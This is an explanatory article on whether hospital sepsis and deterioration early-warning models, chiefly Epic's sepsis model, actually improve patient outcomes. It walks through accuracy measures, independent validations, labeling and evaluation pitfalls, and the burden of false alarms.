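# Do Deployed AI Systems Deliver the Benefits Claimed for Them? Evidence from Hospital Early-Warning Models

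## What a hospital early-warning model does and what a claim of benefit asserts

A hospital early-warning model is software that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis, collapse or death and alerts staff when a score passes a set threshold. Hospitals have used such software for years, and its makers often say that it saves lives. This is a benefit claim, meaning a claim that people are better off with a deployed system than they would have been without it. Whether such a claim is sound depends on the model's accuracy, what doctors and nurses do after an alert, how much the resulting treatment helps, and the comparison used to infer an improvement.

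### Sepsis, deterioration and the case for speed

Sepsis starts with an infection, most often in the lungs, urinary tract, skin or gut. The body's reaction then does damage far from the original site, and organs begin to fail. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as "life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection" and puts the yearly toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths. It reserves the term septic shock for patients whose circulation is also failing and who are more likely to die. In the United States, at least 1.7 million adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care, according to the CDC's *About Sepsis* page.

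Sepsis is hard to recognize. Fever, a fast pulse, confusion and shortness of breath also occur in many other illnesses, and no single test is conclusive. Blood cultures, which look for bacteria in the bloodstream, are positive in only about 10 to 20 percent of patients with sepsis. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10 to 30 percent of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have a nonbacterial infection or no infection at all.

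Some early-warning models are designed to detect any kind of deterioration, meaning a turn for the worse that raises the risk of death or lasting harm. Deterioration happens to 3 to 9 percent of hospital patients, according to the review *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe*. The first signs usually appear some hours before an emergency such as cardiac arrest, but staff on general wards often miss them. Many hospitals have therefore set up rapid response systems, which combine a way of detecting patients in trouble with a team that comes to the bedside. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most of the remaining failures to detection, which relies on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. An early-warning model automates detection but still relies on the human team to respond.

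The usual argument for treating sepsis quickly is that antibiotics, which attack the infection, and fluids, which keep blood flowing to the organs, should do more good before the organs have failed. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, Prescott and colleagues recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour, for patients with septic shock and for those who probably or definitely have sepsis. Where sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a quick investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. They rate the certainty of the evidence behind each of these recommendations as "very low".

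That grade reflects weaknesses in the evidence, most of which comes from studies comparing patients who happened to receive antibiotics early with those who received them late. The two groups also differed in other ways, for which most of the studies adjusted poorly, and the studies measured the delay from different starting points. The two randomized trials that the guideline panel considered found no link between earlier treatment and fewer deaths, although few of their patients were in shock and the gap in treatment times was well under three hours. The panel still made strong recommendations because sepsis kills so many people. Unnecessary antibiotics also cause harm, including allergic reactions, severe bowel infection and the spread of resistant bacteria.

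### From record to outcome

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes one system, Sepsis Watch, in enough detail to follow a patient through it. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives there with a cough and some confusion.

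A nurse takes a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the electronic health record. The laboratory adds his blood results. Sepsis Watch copies new data from the record every five minutes. It has no connection to bedside monitors, so a change that nobody has entered cannot affect his risk score. Once an hour, a neural network trained on tens of thousands of past hospital stays combines these readings with his age, his earlier illnesses and the tests and drugs he has had so far. It then estimates his risk of sepsis as a number between 0 and 1.

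In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed the hospital's staff and described what users see. Each patient appears as a colored card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis. If the man's card turns red at noon, a nurse from the rapid response team, who watches the whole department remotely on a tablet, reads his chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse moves him to a treatment list and checks that his carers complete the "bundle", a fixed set of tests and treatments due within three and six hours. His antibiotics might then start at one o'clock instead of four, and if those three hours matter in his case, the earlier treatment may save his kidneys or his life.

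Other systems update at different intervals and use different scales. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, issues a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The sequence is much the same in all of them: record, score, threshold, alert, response, treatment, outcome.

Any of these steps can fail, and one easily overlooked failure is a correct score that arrives after a clinician already suspects the problem. An emergency physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures for a patient reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The inputs to Duke's model include clinicians' own actions, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation), because these improve its predictions. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026)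 point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the order was already in the record when the software made its prediction, so the model used no future information. But the order reflects a suspicion that a clinician already held, so a model can use it to sort patients correctly without getting anyone treated earlier.

### Accuracy, in 1,000 patients

The standard measures of accuracy are easiest to define with a small, invented example. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 40 of them develop sepsis. The table counts each patient once, and a patient counts as flagged if their score ever crossed the threshold in time.

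| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 24 of 120, or 20 percent. Four in five alerts are false, even though the model flags only one in ten patients without sepsis, because those patients far outnumber the patients with it. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true alerts and 80 false ones, for a PPV of 60 percent. Moving the threshold changes all three measures. Lowering it catches more cases but also produces more false alarms.

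The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a model's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 40 patients with sepsis and the 960 without form 38,400 such pairs. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 32,640 of them, counting each tie as half. Nurses respond to the 120 alerts and never have to choose between the two patients in a pair, and the AUROC alone is not enough to calculate how many of those alerts are false.

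Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. Halving every predicted risk would make the model poorly calibrated but would not change how it ranks patients, so its AUROC would stay the same.

All of these measures depend on deciding who had sepsis, and that decision depends partly on the care patients received. Wong and colleagues count an infection as suspected when staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time, and they count it as sepsis only if the patient also showed signs of organ dysfunction. If an alert leads a doctor to treat the man with the cough at once and he never develops organ dysfunction, the alert is counted as a false alarm even though it worked perfectly. Because treatment changes the outcome that the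 model predicts, Yang and colleagues hold that the effects of acting on a prediction need a separate study design that compares courses of action.

### The counterfactual

A benefit claim is about a difference between two outcomes for the same people. Let Y₁ be the share of a hospital's patients who die with the system running, and Y₀ the share of those same patients who would have died without it. Then

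benefit = Y₀ − Y₁.

The hospital can count Y₁. Nobody can count Y₀, the counterfactual, because those patients did not live through the same weeks a second time with the software switched off. The hospital has to estimate it from other people, such as last year's patients or those on another ward. Write S for the patients with the system and C for the comparison patients without it. The difference in death rates that a study reports is then

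Y₀(C) − Y₁(S) = [Y₀(S) − Y₁(S)] + [Y₀(C) − Y₀(S)].

The first bracket is the benefit, and the second is the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway, for instance because the comparison patients were older or sicker. This second difference is called confounding, and collecting data on more patients of the same kind does not reduce it.

"Without the system" means with ordinary care, which varies, so the same software could bring a real benefit in one hospital and none in another. Prescott and colleagues recommend that hospitals screen acutely ill patients for sepsis in any case. Simple scores based on vital signs are available for this, so the fair comparison will often be with a cheaper tool. Emergency physicians at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that Sepsis Watch would probably be more useful in places where staff think about sepsis less often than they do.

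Of the 40 patients with sepsis among the 1,000, the model flags 24. Suppose that staff already suspected sepsis in 12 of those 24, and that they treat 8 of the other 12 sooner than they otherwise would have. Suppose also that earlier treatment cuts the risk of death for each of the 8 from 10 percent to 5 percent, which is a generous assumption. The expected benefit is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, before subtracting any harm to the 96 people with false alarms. Because the steps multiply, the benefit is zero if any one of them is zero. The benefit would rise to 0.6 if sensitivity rose from 60 to 90 percent with the other proportions unchanged, or if staff acted on all 12 of the patients they had not already suspected, with no change to the model.

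An early-warning program could also benefit patients who never set off an alert, by making staff watch more closely for sepsis. One physician at Duke described becoming more vigilant while waiting for the next call from the Sepsis Watch nurse. But this benefit would come from the whole program, including its training and telephone calls, so a hospital that bought only the software could not count on it.

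### Four claims that people run together

People who argue for early-warning models make at least four different statements, often in the same paragraph:

1. The model predicts well.
2. Staff act sooner.
3. Outcomes improved after launch.
4. The system caused the improvement.

Only the last is a benefit claim. Researchers can show that a model predicts well by running it silently, without showing doctors its scores, so good prediction alone is not evidence that any patient fared better. Prescott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a group of new blood tests for sepsis. They write that better diagnosis might lead to better outcomes, but that no study has measured what happens to patients when hospitals use the tests, and the panel declined to recommend any of them.

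Faster action is closer to what patients care about, but time to antibiotics is a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for survival. It is a useful measure of benefit only to the extent that faster treatment improves survival, and the evidence for that is weak. A hospital can also shorten its average time by quickly giving antibiotics to more people who have no infection.

The statement that outcomes improved after launch may accurately describe the two periods without showing that the system helped, because the hospital may have retrained its nurses or admitted milder cases in the same months. Deaths may also rise after a launch because of a bad influenza season, even though the system prevented some, so a system can help without outcomes improving. The causal claim therefore depends on the estimate of Y₀.

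### Absolute and relative reductions

The same benefit can also seem larger or smaller depending on how it is reported. In the example, 4 of the 40 patients with sepsis (10 percent) would have died without the system, and the expected number with it is 3.6. That is a relative reduction of 10 percent, or an absolute reduction of one percentage point among patients with sepsis, from 10 percent to 9. Among all monitored patients, it is one death averted per 2,500 people, with 300 alerts issued for each death averted.

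Relative figures are repeated most because they sound largest, but they leave out the starting rate. Bignami, Berdini and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review for clinicians, that using one algorithm "led to a significant reduction in in-hospital mortality (39.5%)". The review does not give the earlier death rate. If it was 10 percent, mortality would have fallen by about four percentage points; if it was 2 percent, by less than one. "Led to" also makes a causal claim, and a percentage cannot show whether the study behind it had a sound comparison.

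This matters for AI outside hospitals too, because anyone arguing that a system's risks are worth taking must weigh them against its claimed benefits. An AUROC, or a relative reduction without its starting rate, doesn't show how many people are better off. But if a system does prevent deaths, a hospital that waits for better evidence loses patients it could have saved. Early-warning models are a good place to study the problem because hospitals record every death and the time of every alert, and can switch the software on one ward at a time.

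## Accuracy: what developers reported and what independent tests found

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) runs in hundreds of US hospitals, and outside researchers have tested both of its versions. Its developer, Epic Systems, also makes the electronic health record that the model gets its data from. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts Epic's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56 percent, so for many of them this was the easiest early-warning model to install.

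### Version 1 and its developer's figures

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. A penalty during training keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. The inputs include age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

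Epic's documents gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Customers could read accuracy figures on a company website, but other people mostly learned of them secondhand. In CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), for instance, a customer relays figures from an Epic report. The customer gives the PPV as 16 percent at a threshold of 4 and 50 percent at a threshold of 40. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis, is given as 93 percent at the lower threshold and 97 percent at the higher. The last two numbers look reversed, because a higher threshold leaves more patients with sepsis among the unflagged, but a reader without the report cannot tell where the error arose.

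*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported an early test of the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. A stay counted as sepsis if it had a sepsis diagnosis code. The AUROC was 0.73, below Epic's own range but better than the 0.62 of the early-warning score the hospitals already had. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66 percent and a PPV of 44 percent.

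That PPV depends heavily on the codes, which identified sepsis in 18 percent of the stays. The published figures imply a specificity of about 81 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 21 percent at a hospital where 7 percent of patients had sepsis. The scores also reached the threshold late, a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, so the hospitals' existing program may already have identified some of these patients. Bennett and colleagues note that the model was not running in the emergency departments, which could explain part of the delay.

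### The Michigan test

The first validation without Epic's involvement came from the University of Michigan's hospital system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

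At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33 percent, its specificity was 83 percent, and its positive predictive value was 12 percent.

Several news reports, including MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), stated that the model classified patients correctly 63 percent of the time. They misread the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. At the threshold of 6, the model classified about 80 percent of hospitalizations correctly. A model that never flagged anyone would have classified 93 percent correctly, so this percentage is a poor measure of performance when a condition is rare.

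An early-warning model can help most with patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 660 received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. An alert might have helped the other 183, who make up 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis. Some reports misreported this as 7 percent of the patients whom clinicians had missed. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 percent of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag also received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Clinicians were therefore late with roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged about 21 percent of them. That is three times the reported 7 percent, but still a poor result for a tool meant to find these patients. Late antibiotics are an imperfect sign of missed sepsis, since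 the drug may arrive late even when a doctor recognizes the illness at once.

### Epic's reply and the dispute over billing codes

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that each hospital had to tune the model before using it.

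A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it missed at 6. Michigan's operations committee, not the researchers, had chosen 6 for live alerts, and Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8. More importantly, no choice of threshold could have raised the AUROC of 0.63. EHRIntelligence reported on a later study that examined thresholds of 8 to 10. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspicion of infection one to two and a half hours before the score got that high, and the model could have identified only 13 to 20 percent of patients usefully earlier than clinicians did.

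Epic also pointed out that the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This is a fair reading of the number, which the researchers used to criticize the model. To help those patients, however, staff would have had to find them among 6,971 flagged hospitalizations, or about one in 38. Epic cited the Colorado study as further support.

The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic answered that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. Both statements can be true, because customers could inspect the model but patients and independent researchers without a customer's access could not.

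The biggest disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic trained version 1 to predict sepsis as recorded in hospital billing codes, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. More seriously, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognizes is unlikely to get a code for it. Training then treats that patient as a non-case, and the model learns to give similar patients low scores. Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021) quotes Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician and co-author of the 2021 study, as saying that the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

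Singh also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. That seems right. A model can predict billing codes well and still give poor warnings, which are what a hospital buys it for. But the Michigan definition was imperfect too. It combined the CDC's surveillance criteria with a rule that also started from diagnosis codes, then required a failing organ and abnormal vital signs or blood counts within six hours of each other.

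### Results at other hospitals

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on all 145,885 adult visits in 2023 to the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes. Over the whole hospital stay, the model flagged 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 41.5 percent. Its PPV was 31.4 percent.

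The results were much worse once timing counted. Only 550 patients developed sepsis within six hours after an alert, which Ostermayer and colleagues report as a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a PPV of 7.6 percent. The sensitivity calculation excludes 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six-hour window; measured against all 5,433 cases, sensitivity would be 10 percent. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. The paper's timing analysis puts 1,126 patients within six hours of an alert, which is inconsistent with the 550 in its main table, but under either count the model often alerted physicians to sepsis they could already see.

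Michigan and Houston might have been unusually hard places for the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more complex illnesses. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently at four health systems for their 2026 study, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals that produced them, but they were a bad guide to how the model would perform at other hospitals.

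### How an honest test can overstate accuracy

A test can follow accepted methods and still make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose the doctor treating the 70-year-old man with a cough orders blood cultures and a lactate test at 1:30 and antibiotics at 2:00. The man's risk score crosses the threshold at 2:15, and at 3:00 his blood results show organ dysfunction, so he now meets the definition of sepsis. By the usual count, the model predicted his sepsis 45 minutes in advance, even though his doctor had ordered the tests 45 minutes before the score crossed the threshold.

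One source of the trouble is the outcome label, the rule for deciding who had sepsis and when it began. Many recent studies, including the 2026 one by Wong and colleagues, use an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3 and infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes patients with sepsis who never received such orders. If a model flags a septic patient whom clinicians overlooked, the alert therefore counts as false.

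The label can also put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert four hours before that onset would count as early, but it would reach these clinicians about three hours after they wanted to begin treatment.

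The inputs are a second source of inflation. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. For the man with the cough, the antibiotic order at 2:00 helps raise his score at 2:15, and the test then counts the doctor's judgment as the software's. Jenna Wiens, a Michigan computer scientist, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

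Kamran, Tjandra, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this could matter in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When they ordered antibiotics, they did so a median of 55 minutes before that point. The researchers then took each patient's highest score from version 1 up to each of three successively earlier cutoff times.

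| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Using only scores from before the first blood culture, the AUROC was 0.53. Writers often misreport the fall from 0.87 to 0.53 as a fall in the share of patients identified. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model identified high-risk patients "in 87% of cases", then in 63 percent before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 percent before a blood culture. These numbers are AUROCs, and the shares of cases flagged are in the sensitivity column. The middle figure also uses scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and clinicians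 had usually begun to act by the time patients met them.

Most of the drop occurs because the 0.87 includes scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which came too late to predict it. The further fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects the role of clinicians' suspicion, but does not measure its effect exactly, because the earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less information. The median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria.

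Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, so perhaps 0.06 of Epic's loss reflects its use of clinicians' actions. This estimate is rough because two models can respond differently to thin data. Yang and colleagues also warn that an earlier cutoff changes which patients and scores remain, so the difference between two AUROCs cannot directly measure how much clinical judgment contributed. However much it contributed, version 1 at Michigan ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians acted.

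The last source of inflated accuracy is choosing one score from many. A model that issues a score every 15 minutes produces 96 a day for each patient. An encounter-level evaluation reduces them to one, usually the highest. A prediction-level evaluation checks whether sepsis followed each score, or each hour, within a set time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same patients, using version 2 of Epic's model, without local training, in 31,951 hospitalizations and emergency visits at three hospitals near Boston. The software ran silently, so it could not influence care.

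The researchers' encounter-level test used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5 percent. In the prediction-level test, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the average PPV about 4 percent. In a further test, they silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, so an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one. The AUROC dropped to 0.53.

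Two features of the encounter-level method help to explain the gap. It does not count false alarms that a patient with sepsis sets off more than eight hours before onset. It also gives patients unequal numbers of chances to score high. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which allows about 19 scores, whereas an eight-hour window before sepsis allows 32. A useless model whose scores each had a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, regardless of the patient, would flag 17 percent of patients with 19 scores and 28 percent of those with 32, so it would appear to detect sepsis. Real scores are not independent of one another, as this example assumes, but the longer window still makes the model look more accurate.

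The same effect can also lower a model's AUROC. Among the hospital inpatients Kamran and colleagues studied, those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. Taking each patient's highest score gave many patients without sepsis far more chances to score high, which may be why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. An encounter-level AUROC therefore depends partly on how long patients stay, which can bias it up or down.

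Tuttle and colleagues note that prediction-level results depend on the chosen time windows and are harder to interpret clinically. Whether prediction-level or encounter-level results are more useful depends on what the hospital does with the output. If a first alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, judging the model once per encounter is reasonable. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside in response to a particular alert needs the prediction-level PPV.

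### Version 2

Epic released a revised model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on corporate documents, reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2, while more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

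Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Each site had first trained the model on its own records. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
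|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

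Version 2 is the better predictor. The best evidence is a comparison of both versions on the same patients, because the 0.63 from 2021 came from a different hospital and used a different definition of sepsis. At the same 60 percent sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7 to 14 percent, about half that of version 2. Version 2 also did better at every site and at every threshold. But the comparison favored version 2, which had been fitted to local data and whose alerts were live while version 1 ran silently. A live alert can prompt the orders that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from version 1.

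The second row of results addresses the most damaging objection to version 1. The researchers moved the cutoff back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture whenever one came before the sepsis criteria, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases that version 2 caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. This is progress, but an order is only a proxy for what a clinician knows. A doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything, and an equally worried nurse may take vital signs more often, which gives the model more data.

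Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold would be applying a far stricter test than Michigan. Each hospital therefore needs its own results before it can choose a threshold, even for a model with a good AUROC elsewhere.

The 60 percent sensitivity also leaves out many of the sickest arrivals. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the researchers excluded them. If they count as missed cases, sensitivity falls to about 42 percent at Michigan, 48 percent at MetroHealth, 51 percent in Oregon and 54 percent at Emory. These lower figures are better estimates of the share of a hospital's sepsis cases that will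 set off a timely alert, although it would be harsh to blame the software for failing to predict an illness that patients already had when they arrived.

Length of stay may explain some of the differences between sites. The median patient received 11 scores at MetroHealth and 16 at Emory, but 83 in Oregon and 93 at Michigan. Encounter-level AUROC was higher at the two sites where patients had fewer scores. Length of stay cannot explain all of the differences, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when the researchers evaluated each score separately. They suggest that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth.

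When each score was judged on the next four hours, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, well above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found. Local training may account for part of the difference, and so may the method of testing. The Boston researchers calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours, and the scores were highest in the first two hours. Pooling all hours probably raises the AUROC of a model that gives high scores early in the stay, and testing hour by hour removes that advantage.

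This time, Epic's own figures, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for version 2, agree well with the independent results. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025 as the source for these figures, nearly three years after the version's release. Hospitals that adopted the model in between had no published independent multicenter validation to compare with Epic's figures.

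None of these results is evidence that version 2 benefits patients. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to evaluate outcomes such as mortality. All four health systems switched directly from version 1's live alerts to version 2's, so the study had no comparison group of patients without alerts. Version 2's median lead of several hours over the first clinical order gives staff a chance to treat patients sooner, which version 1 rarely gave them at Michigan.

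## From alert to action: false alarms, alert fatigue and overtreatment

An alert that comes several hours early does not help a patient if nobody has time to respond to it. Responding can also do harm, for example when a false alarm leads clinicians to give antibiotics to a patient without sepsis. Both problems grow with the number of false alarms, which depends on how rare sepsis is and how good the model is.

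### Why most alerts are false

PPV follows from three numbers: the prevalence *p* (the share of patients who develop sepsis), the sensitivity and the specificity.

PPV = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

In the 2026 test of Epic's version 2, Wong and colleagues found a prevalence of 4.1 percent at Michigan and 3.5 percent at Emory. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, specificity was 83 percent at Michigan and 94 percent at Emory. The formula gives these results for 10,000 patients at each site.

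| | Michigan | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 410 | 350 |
| True alerts | 246 | 210 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,590 | 9,650 |
| False alerts | 1,630 | 579 |
| PPV | 13% | 27% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6.6 | 2.8 |

The published PPV for Emory is 25 percent, and rounding can explain the gap. A specificity of 93.5 percent rounds to 94, but the half-point difference adds 48 false alarms among 9,650 people, which lowers the PPV to 25 percent. For half of Michigan's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 97.4 percent.

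False alarms make up a larger share of alerts when a condition is rarer. Clinical deterioration affects about 2 percent of US hospital admissions (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*). A deterioration model with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would therefore have a PPV below 7 percent. Hospitals rarely publish the real figure. An earlier review cited in the same paper found published accuracy results from after deployment for only one of 14 systems.

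The staff time that alerts take can be estimated from Michigan's data, which cover about 270 encounters a day, including emergency visits. If each patient could set off only one alert per stay, staff would receive about 51 alerts a day, 44 of them false. If a nurse needs ten minutes to open the chart, see the patient and record a decision, the alerts would take eight and a half hours of work a day, or 76 minutes for each true case. At Emory, each true case would take 38 minutes. Staff will already have suspected sepsis in some of the true cases, so each useful alert takes more staff time than these figures suggest.

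Repeat alerts add to staff workload. With version 1 at Michigan, staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have had to evaluate 8 people to find one case of sepsis, Karandeep Singh told the University of Michigan. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6 to find sepsis in the next four hours, the number would have risen to 109, according to Healthcare Innovation. For version 2, the same four-hour figure ranged from 24 at Emory to 69 at Michigan.

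### Alerts in 24 hospitals, before and during COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, 9 percent of patients set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after the first case, 21 percent did, and two weeks after that, 23 percent. On a full 30-bed ward, the rise from 9 to 23 percent would mean about seven alerts a day instead of three. If each alert took ten minutes, staff would spend 69 minutes a day on them instead of 27.

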